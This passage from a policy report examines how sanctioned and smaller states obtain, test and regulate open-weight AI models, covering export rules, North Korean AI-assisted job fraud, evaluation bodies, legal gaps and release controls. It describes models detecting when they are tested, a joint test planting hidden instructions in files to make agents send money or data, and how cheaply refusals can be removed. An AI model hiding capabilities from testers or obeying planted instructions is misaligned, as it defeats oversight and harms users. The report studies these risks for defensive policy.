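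The draft matters for open weights mainly because of the power it would give Beijing over future releases. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes automatic licences for eligible open-source releases, and the ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that companies could essentially export as soon as they had filed. But requiring companies to file before publishing would give the government advance notice of their models. If officials later made licences for strong models discretionary, they could delay or prevent a release without a new law. It is also unclear how they would treat a general model that can write good attack code. Xinhua lists technology for generating malicious code among the banned items and AI-assisted discovery of flaws among the restricted ones, and models like Kimi K3.1 Pro can do both to some degree.

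Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries had shown no public sign of adopting it by early December. From October 16 until the revised list takes effect, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires exporters of the listed technologies to register the recipient, destination, purpose and value before transferring or licensing anything abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the interim rule did not stop the strongest open release of the year.

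Beijing has reasons to keep open-weight releases going. The Jamestown Foundation argues that they partly make up for China's shortage of advanced chips, because developers around the world improve Chinese models. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing could pursue both aims if companies released good models and kept their best ones closed. Sanctioned states would then still get new weights, but the models would be further behind the frontier than those they get today.

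### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro from its website, every existing copy would keep working, and anyone who had one could pass it on. A government can inconvenience a law-abiding firm in Germany by threatening companies within its reach that host copies, but it can't find a copy on a disconnected server in Pyongyang or prove that none is there.

Governments can therefore restrict only future models, and only if every developer that publishes strong models cooperates. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing before they released Kimi K3.1 Pro or any comparable model, a state could have used Amazon's Ergo instead and lost less than three months. If all developers stopped publishing, states limited to today's models would fall further behind every month. At the rate of improvement Mozilla measured, closed models could handle tasks about four and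 a half times as long as today's models can after one year, and about 20 times as long after two.

How much a state loses by relying on an old model depends on the use. In hacking, defenders with newer models would find and fix many of the flaws that an old model can exploit, but attackers could still use the old model to study new patches and target anyone slow to install them. A propaganda operation would lose little, since CopyCop ran its sites with a small Llama model. Drones would lose even less, since the V2U was reportedly still choosing targets in 2025 with a network from 2020. Biological knowledge doesn't expire, so an old model's advice would remain as dangerous as it was at release.

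A state cut off from new base models could also keep improving the model it had through fine-tuning, retrieval and better tools. These improvements would make up for the lack of new base models only for a while, but they would delay the effect of the cut-off. That effect would come too late if the model was already dangerous.

### AI as a way around sanctions

North Korea provides the best evidence that AI also helps states evade sanctions. Thousands of its citizens work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay to the government. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up after Russia ended the United Nations' monitoring, estimated that these workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. In the United States, accomplices often keep the workers' company laptops in their homes so that the workers seem to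 be in the country. One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies in a scheme that brought in more than $17 million.

North Koreans who take jobs at American companies under false identities once needed years of training in programming and English. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operators had used Claude to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and do the daily work at large American companies. Some seemed unable to write basic code or exchange professional messages without it. OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write résumés for similar schemes, and Microsoft found workers using a face-swapping program to put their photographs on stolen identity documents. A shortage of these skills used to limit how many people the government could send, so the marginal effect of AI is probably large here. It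 is unknown how much of the income is due to AI, because the scheme was already earning hundreds of millions of dollars before language models could do the work.

North Korea earns more from theft. The monitoring team counted $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from a single attack on the exchange Bybit that February, which the FBI put at about $1.5 billion. The hackers broke into a developer's computer at a company that supplied software to Bybit, then changed the software so that Bybit's staff unknowingly approved a transfer to them. There is no public evidence that they needed a language model. Google has since reported that a North Korean group used Gemini to research cryptocurrency, look for wallet data and write messages to victims. These uses help with preparation more than with the theft itself.

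AI also helps with forging documents. In 2025 the South Korean security company Genians found that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to make an image of a South Korean military identity card, which it attached to emails meant to infect the recipients' computers. The purpose was espionage, but the same method would work for evading sanctions, where a forged identity card could support a job application or pass a bank's identity check. There is little public evidence that Russian or Iranian buyers use language models to forge shipping papers or invent front companies, though neither task would be hard for a current model.

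Nearly all the models named in these cases are closed. North Korea could get most of the same help by running Kimi K3 on its own servers, which it could afford. At the price of the Indian shipment to Russia, $1.5 billion would buy about 5,500 servers with 44,000 chips, far more than North Korea needs to run any model. To train a frontier model, it would also have to find someone willing to sell it that many servers, smuggle them in and supply more than 50 megawatts of steady power.

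The remote workers may also be the easiest way into an AI company, because they already have accounts on their employers' networks. In June 2025, American prosecutors said the scheme had given overseas conspirators access to export-controlled military technology at a Californian defence contractor that builds AI-powered equipment.

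## Can these states test and regulate the models they adopt?

Most states without frontier compute could run simple safety tests on a downloaded model. Only a few have the staff and secret test material to find out whether the model would help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. Outside the European Union, hardly any laws require anyone to run such a test or act on the result.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation needs

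A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm. Testers first identify the decision the result will inform, such as whether a ministry may connect the model to its network. They then choose tasks and try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, rewording instructions and removing its refusals. Testers call this step elicitation, and if they do it badly, a dangerous model looks safe. They run each task several times, score the answers, and compare them with what people can do without the model. Most of these steps appear in a guide that ten government testing bodies finished in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

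Computing power is seldom the main obstacle to testing. At the developer's prices, ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2. Much of the expense comes from building the test. If the questions are public, developers can train on them, and a good set of weapons questions could help an attacker. Canada's institute therefore recommends that testers publish their methods but withhold weapons and hacking data. Testers also need people who can judge whether the model's advice would work. For biology, those people need laboratory experience and usually a security clearance.

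Testing a closed model also requires the developer's cooperation. Schwab and colleagues note that independent testers describe their access as inconsistent and lasting days rather than weeks. Testers of an open-weight model need nobody's permission, and they can take as long as they like, fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and examine its internal activity as it answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that some safety research is impossible through an ordinary interface. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has an interest in arguing for openness.

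Internal access is becoming more valuable because models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as a result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites models detecting tests with up to 80 percent accuracy. Testers who see only a model's answers can hardly tell whether it would behave as well outside the test. With access to the weights, they can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, though these methods are still unreliable.

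Evidence from Africa also suggests that skill and control matter more than hardware. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. In one, hospitals in five countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that needed only one consumer graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis. In another, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI ran its own speech-recognition study with about 20 GPU-hours. This was one of only two projects rated highly independent, and the teams running both controlled the design as well as the resources. Most of the twelve projects dealt with African languages or medicine, and tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking would be much harder to staff.

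### What the law requires in twenty jurisdictions

The fullest evidence on regulation is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Peru, Chile, Canada and Australia.

The researchers read official texts, including bills, published by July 30, 2026. They kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed a risk specific to such models, such as help with weapons. They coded each relevant section for its subject, its legal force, who bears the duty and what happens after a breach. They recorded a provision as absent only after a fixed search. Claude helped code about four fifths of the entries. A researcher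 checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

| Subject | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing severe risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions, binding in 4 | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to an authority |
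| Testing models | 136 provisions, 6 of them binding | 90 provide for self-assessment, and most set no pass mark |
| Bans | 127: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities, 13 on outcomes | 56% do not say how anyone would detect a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Only 3 set both a deadline and a consequence |

The gaps are widest for catastrophic risks. Only one ban concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Tests of what a model adds to a person's abilities are the closest measure of marginal risk. They appear in only two documents, an EU code of practice and a description of AISI's methods, neither of which is a law.

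Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can publish a warning or advise a minister. Their lack of power is partly deliberate, since developers are more willing to share a model with a body that can't fine them. That reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, which a tester can download.

The survey is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed results count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty. This inconsistency matters little in practice, because Article 30 only calls for companies to try to have certain high-impact systems certified. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted stricter duties, but none of the four bills has passed.

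The 22 percent figure probably understates the pressure on companies in some places. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance could lose its licence. But the survey counts each section of a document as one provision, however weak, so a high count doesn't mean strong regulation. The twenty are also not a representative sample, and the survey leaves out defence.

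The most useful rules for models that a government itself adopts are those for its own agencies. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires a check before release and another after a major model update. A ministry could apply either rule to a downloaded model without help from the company that trained it.

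### The evaluation bodies

Britain's AISI is by far the strongest evaluation body in this group, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds it more transparent than any other voluntary arrangement, but notes that its mandate changed twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. AISI has no statutory powers, and companies decide which closed models to submit.

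The figures in the table come from different years and are only roughly comparable.

| Body | Money and staff | Testing work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Tests of leading open and closed models; a lead in all three joint tests |
| Japan | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a plan to reach about 200 | Guides to testing; a lead in the second joint test |
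| South Korea | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Its own variations in the third joint test |
| Singapore | Part of a research centre founded with S$50 million | Public testing tools; a lead in all three joint tests |
| India | Launched in 2025 as a network of universities and institutes | Outside the joint tests |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Language work and analysis in the joint tests |
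| France | Formed in 2025 from existing agencies | Advice on testing with few resources; its own variations in the third joint test |
| Gulf states | The Emirates created a federal AI authority with enforcement powers in June 2026 | No evaluation body in the Emirates, by the survey's count |

Canada's institute has a budget of about C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's. An institute that size can study a few questions well, but it can't test every strong open model for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks when new models appear every few months. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing on the public record.

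### The Network's joint tests

Ten of these bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

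The Network has published three joint tests. In the first, from November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They used two programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), to learn how differences in method affect results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presents lessons about testing rather than a verdict on the model. The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

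The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on hacking. Singapore's part had 158 tasks in English, which members translated into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a stranger. The tools were simulated. The participants tested one closed and one open-weight model, used two further models to judge the results, and checked the judgements by hand.

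The members did not share this work equally. Adan and colleagues examined the published records of all three tests and found that the institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the three tests. Canada is rich, so poverty alone doesn't explain this, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that works in one of these languages would need people to check the scores.

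None of the three tests focused on biological or chemical weapons, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by November 2026. Members have therefore learned a good deal from the Network about how to test, but little from its joint work about which current models are dangerous.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The three sanctioned states are outside both the Network and the survey. Russia has institutions that could support testing. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences opened a centre for trusted AI in 2021, and in 2024 it helped found a consortium on AI security with the digital ministry's support. The consortium mainly works on protecting AI systems from attack, which is a different problem from finding out whether a model can help build a weapon. Iran adopted a national AI strategy in 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone is testing models.

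All three states have weapons scientists and government hackers who could write and score serious tests. They would probably keep the results secret, so a lack of published tests would reveal little about what they know. Their aims may also differ from AISI's. A service that plans to attack other countries has good reason to measure a model's hacking ability, but it would do so to choose the best model for its attacks.

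### What the makers of national models publish

Some companies outside the United States and China have published plans for managing dangerous capabilities in their models. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, issued a framework in February 2025 that sets thresholds for biological weapons and hacking capabilities, and protections that apply once a model reaches those thresholds. South Korea's Naver published a framework in 2024 that calls for evaluating models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies worldwide that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so outsiders still need the test results for each model.

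Reports on individual national models tend to focus on everyday safety. For example, researchers in the Emirates built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They tested the fine-tuned model for refusal of harmful requests, resistance to tricks and protection of private data. These tests don't measure how much the model could help someone who had removed its refusals.

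India's Sarvam AI built its 2025 model Sarvam-M on a Mistral model and emphasised its results in Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Mistral, a French company, has signed the EU's code of practice, which includes tests for catastrophic risks in the most capable models. The public institutions behind Switzerland's Apertus trained it from scratch and published the means to reconstruct its training data, so outsiders can check whether the data included dangerous documents. Buyers of most other models have to rely on what the developer says about the training data.

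The limited documentation of these models poses a modest danger for now, because most are much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which an attacker can download instead. Gaps in documentation would matter more if a state fine-tuned a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro on sensitive scientific data and then published it. Most sovereign projects publish their models.

### Who tests military versions?

Defence ministries usually test their own systems, and outsiders seldom see the results. India's armed forces issued a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, and Britain's defence ministry published rules for dependable AI the following month. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether any new weapon would be illegal. Members need not publish their reviews, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined the protocol. It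 is also debatable whether a language model that advises a headquarters counts as a weapon.

Even a conscientious military would struggle to test an AI agent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found that these practices rely on assumptions that agents weaken:

- Testers can describe in advance what the system may see and do, but an agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works.
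- The system stays the same after the test, but an agent with a memory changes as it is used.
- Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave, but several agents working together can do things that none of them does alone.
- A human can supervise the system, but an agent may act too quickly or opaquely for its operator to follow.

A military can follow every step of its testing procedure and still not know how the system will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are possible as methods mature. A military might show that an agent stays within a limited mission and that software blocks certain actions, and it might measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. It would also have to keep monitoring the agent in service and set an expiry date for the test results. That requires a permanent testing staff, which a small military is unlikely to have.

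The small vision models in drones are easier to test. Their weights normally stay fixed during a flight, and a military can fly the drones over a range with known targets and decoys and count the errors. A state that fields such a drone without knowing its error rate is probably acting from haste or indifference rather than lacking a way to test it.

### Can a small state rely on tests by others?

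A small state often doesn't need its own AISI to find out whether a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, because it can rely on tests by others. If AISI finds that an open model can attack weakly defended company networks, that finding is as useful to Kenya as to the UK. It also stays valid after the model is adapted, since anyone can go back to the original download. Testers can anticipate some adaptations too, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful use before releasing it.

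A reassuring test result is much less reliable once a state changes the model. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. New data or tools can also give the model abilities that the original lacked. A health ministry that trained a model on its clinic notes could not assume that AISI's results for the base model still held. It also could not repeat AISI's most sensitive tests, because institutes withhold the questions.

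The ministry could do part of the work itself by giving the model the same 200 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, in the ministry's own language and with its own tools connected. If refusals fell from 95 percent to 60 percent, it would know that the training had damaged the safeguards, and it could add a filter or retrain the model. A few engineers could do this without weapons scientists. France's institute similarly advises testers with few resources to start with a light test and go deeper only if they find something.

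The ministry could send its adapted weights to an institute that already has secret tests for hacking and biology. Adan and colleagues want the Network to give each member direct access to models and let each lead at least one part of a joint test, which would help more members learn to test models themselves. A civilian ministry in a friendly country might accept such an arrangement. But outside testing is least likely for the adapted models that could do the most harm, because a defence ministry is unlikely to hand its model to another country's testers and a state preparing an attack would have no reason to.

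## Do rules aimed at frontier developers miss these states?

None of the main AI rules binds a defence ministry that downloads a model and fine-tunes it. Rules for frontier developers can still affect the ministry indirectly by influencing which models it can download and when. The protection this gives depends on how well defenders use the months before a capability becomes downloadable, and on whether open models would slow down if frontier development did.

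### Whom the rules bind

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. Gomes describes two compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models, and to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU.

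The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The law mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required such transparency about weapons and hacking risks and seldom prescribed technical safeguards.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump and six American companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), the accord is "morally binding", covers frontier models and may lead to legislation. No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

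Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed stricter rules on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day wait internally.

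According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. American legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks it could move forward when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

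| Regime | Whom it binds | Why a defence ministry drops out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Too little compute; military use excluded; usually outside the EU |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Too little compute; outside California's reach |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Did not sign |
| Amodei's proposal | Frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | Does not train frontier models; outside US law |
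| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Labs that agree to it | Not a party |

### How the ministry drops out

A defence ministry that fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of military text would use about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly half a million times less than even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The EU also has a rule for people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. The model's size is the same in both cases, so only the amount of text matters:

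compute for modification / compute for original = new tokens / original tokens

If the Chinese developer trained the model on ten trillion tokens, the ministry's 100 million tokens are one hundred-thousandth of that. To count as a provider, the ministry would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as much text as it has.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the cutoff for becoming a provider is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training South Korea's A.X K1 from scratch took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a state could use that much compute to modify a Chinese model and still not become a provider.

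The rule sensibly spares a company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions from the duties of a frontier developer. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because removing a model's refusals takes hardly any compute.

A larger modification would make little difference to a defence ministry, because the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states. If the ministry lent its system to the police, the Act could apply to that use.

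Most of these ministries are also outside the EU. The Commission can threaten a foreign company with fines or the loss of its European customers, but the Indian and Iranian defence ministries have no such business to lose. Closing only one of these gaps would change little. A threshold low enough to cover the ministry's 13 hours on one chip would also cover thousands of university projects, and the military exclusion would still apply. If the EU repealed that exclusion, the Act might bind the French defence ministry but not the Russian one.

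The Act can apply to the Chinese company that trained the model if the company offers it in Europe. But Tse and colleagues point out that a developer's internal controls do not transfer with the weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour.

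As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold will also miss more models with abilities once found only above it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Distillation can reduce the compute needed further, because the new model learns from one that someone else has already trained.

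### The case for regulating only the frontier

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the largest new models. Few companies can train these models, and the enormous data centres required are hard to hide. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. No authority could evaluate all of them, and most pose no catastrophic risk. Inspectors who can visit only a few sites should therefore focus on frontier developers.

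Testing closed models also shows what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The skill at long network attacks that caused alarm in April 2026 was available in an open-weight model by November, so a government that took the April results seriously had about seven months to prepare.

Rules on developers can reach further than rules on users. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of its training data, every copy of the model lacks it, including the ministry's. The thresholds also apply to open-weight developers whose models are large enough. Tse and colleagues also recommend the strictest checks for releases that surpass the best closed models, and light checks for releases well below them. A model that offers nothing new adds little risk, so checking it thoroughly would waste the time of scarce testers.

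All this is a good reason to regulate frontier developers first, but the case for regulating only them depends on how much time the lag gives defenders.

### Is the lag long enough?

North Korea has shown what a state can do with a tool that others developed and published. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool for attacking that flaw, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. On May 12, the WannaCry malware began using the tool to spread, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

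Open-weight models lag the newest closed models in hacking by four to seven months, by most estimates. That is longer than the 59 days WannaCry's victims had to install an available update. An organisation that installs updates promptly would therefore have time to fix flaws found with the closed models. But many hospitals and small ministries are still as slow to update as WannaCry's victims were, and a few more months may make little difference to them. Zhang adds that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against every route, and cites an early poll in which experts expected AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

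Biological defences take longer. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and the international goal for the next pandemic is 100 days. Laws take even longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California passed SB 53 in less than a year, but only after the governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. A government that waits for each new capability before legislating will be too late. It can avoid this by passing general duties in advance, such as a requirement to install security updates within two weeks.

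A pause at the frontier would give defenders more time to prepare for future models, but it would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro on every server that already runs it. Unless the pause also covered open-weight developers, open models would keep improving for some months until they matched the paused closed models, eliminating the lag between the two.

### Would a slower frontier slow open models?

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are 4.4 months behind, or roughly 0.8 of a doubling. Suppose closed developers slow to one doubling every 11 months.

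If open models only copy the frontier, they slow down with it. A year later they can handle tasks about twice as long as now, instead of four and a half times as long. If open models keep to the pace that Mozilla measured for them, one doubling every 3.9 months, they catch up:

1/3.9 − 1/11 ≈ 0.166 doublings per month

0.8 / 0.166 ≈ 4.8 months

In that case, anyone could download the world's best model within five months, provided its developer still published the weights.

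A slower frontier would probably slow open models somewhat and also shorten their lag. If the American accusations of mass distillation are correct, Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would learn less if the frontier slowed. But Moonshot also saw its model's hacking ability rise steadily through the company's own further training. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, which the company trained under severe chip restrictions and said rivaled leading closed models.

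The effect on imitators also depends on the form of the slowdown. Distillation requires answers from a model, so keeping a model from the public slows imitators even if its developer keeps training, but it also keeps the model from most defenders. A waiting period slows the developer but not imitators if the company keeps selling its current model, because imitators can keep learning from it. By early December the best open model was 93 days behind, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of that lead if open developers did not slow down as well.

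Amodei's proposals partly address this. He rejects a general pause because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors slowed down, but the calculation above gives an independent reason to include China, since slowing only American companies could leave open models in the lead.

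### Conditions before release

Acting before publication is the most direct way to affect what a ministry can download. Tse and colleagues suggest sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer publishes a green model in full, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. Before deciding, it fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, to find out what a skilled user could get out of the weights. The limit should be stricter than for a closed model, since the developer cannot add safeguards after release.

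For example, Z.ai staged its August 2026 release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other customers got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.ai helped to write. Ament and colleagues later used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, so the staged release gave some defenders a head start but did not remove the model's ability to build such attacks.

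The framework also sets the limit partly by how well a society could withstand misuse of the model. That is reasonable for a product sold in one country, but published weights reach every country at once. A model that Britain could cope with might be too dangerous for states with weaker defences. A developer that accounted for this would have to set its limit by the least prepared country, which would block many releases that would do little harm elsewhere.

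Testing and delay cost a developer money, and a competitor may publish first. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Governments have acknowledged that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so. Tests that find no danger also don't prove that a model is safe.

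As a compromise, developers can give the weights only to approved users, but the weights can still leak. In February 2023 Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum. A state's intelligence service could probably obtain a restricted model even more easily, for example through a university that had legitimate access. The restrictions would be more of an obstacle to a small state without such a service.

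### A US-Chinese understanding on open weights

Companies in the United States and China make the strongest open-weight models, so those two governments could set conditions for nearly all of them. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are a promising subject for an agreement, because researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets a standard. They propose starting with a technical working group that shares concerns and methods, then moving to common standards for high-risk models.

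Inspection after publication comes too late to prevent a dangerous release. But a limit on publication would be unusually easy to verify, since a company cannot publish weights in secret. By contrast, American inspectors might never find out if a Chinese company privately gave a strong model to the Russian defence ministry. An agreement would therefore work better against small states and armed groups, which depend on public downloads, than against a close partner of the United States or China.

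The US and Chinese governments both have mixed motives. In July 2026, they signalled that they would rein in open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The US was expected to put some Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, and China was considering export restrictions. That same month, President Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, the Atlantic Council reports. Loke and Casper say that China values open weights as a way to weaken the effect of American chip controls, and that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay, but a hotline is far less than an agreement on what companies may publish.

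### Limits built into chips

Export controls determine who gets chips, but Gomes proposes governing how the chips are used after delivery. Mechanisms would record large training runs and block work above a set amount unless the user could show that it was authorised. An international body with some of the functions of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system. Gomes sees this as an alternative to restricting models, since states could keep downloading weights while inspectors watched how people used them.

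The idea could work for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips for months. It would do little about the ministry in the example, which needs only one chip, and it wouldn't affect the small vision models in drones. Manufacturers also built the world's current stock of chips without such controls, and a state could keep its old chips running for years. Governments could abuse a system that records what people compute, and Gomes acknowledges the need to protect civil liberties.

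### Duties on the sites that host models

Sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope distribute most open-weight models. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites could check users' identities and monitor downloads. They could also remove versions with disabled safeguards. This would inconvenience an operation like CopyCop, which probably ran a ready-made "uncensored" Llama, and a small state without the engineers to modify a model itself.

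Duties on sites that host models would add more protection against unskilled users than against states with a cyber service. A well-staffed ministry could download the original model and remove its refusals in an afternoon. It needs only one copy, which it can get through a front company or a file-sharing network. Users also upload modified models without the original restrictions. Checking every upload would take many staff, and honest researchers would have to identify themselves to download a model.

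### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Governments can also assume that a capability will spread and prepare before it does. They could require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, replace old software in hospitals, and give defenders early access to the newest models. A US executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, according to The Wire China.

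These measures work whether the attacker downloaded its model, stole it or was given it privately. They don't require cooperation from China or the hostile state. They also help against attackers who use no AI, so governments would lose little if their predictions were wrong.

Preparation has to happen in every country, but the least prepared states are often the poorest. Paying for a neighbour's software updates or laboratory security might be one of the cheaper ways for a rich state to reduce its own risk, since malware and disease cross borders. Preparation helps less with military use, because better hospital software won't stop a drone or make a commander question a model's advice.

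### The argument over banning open weights

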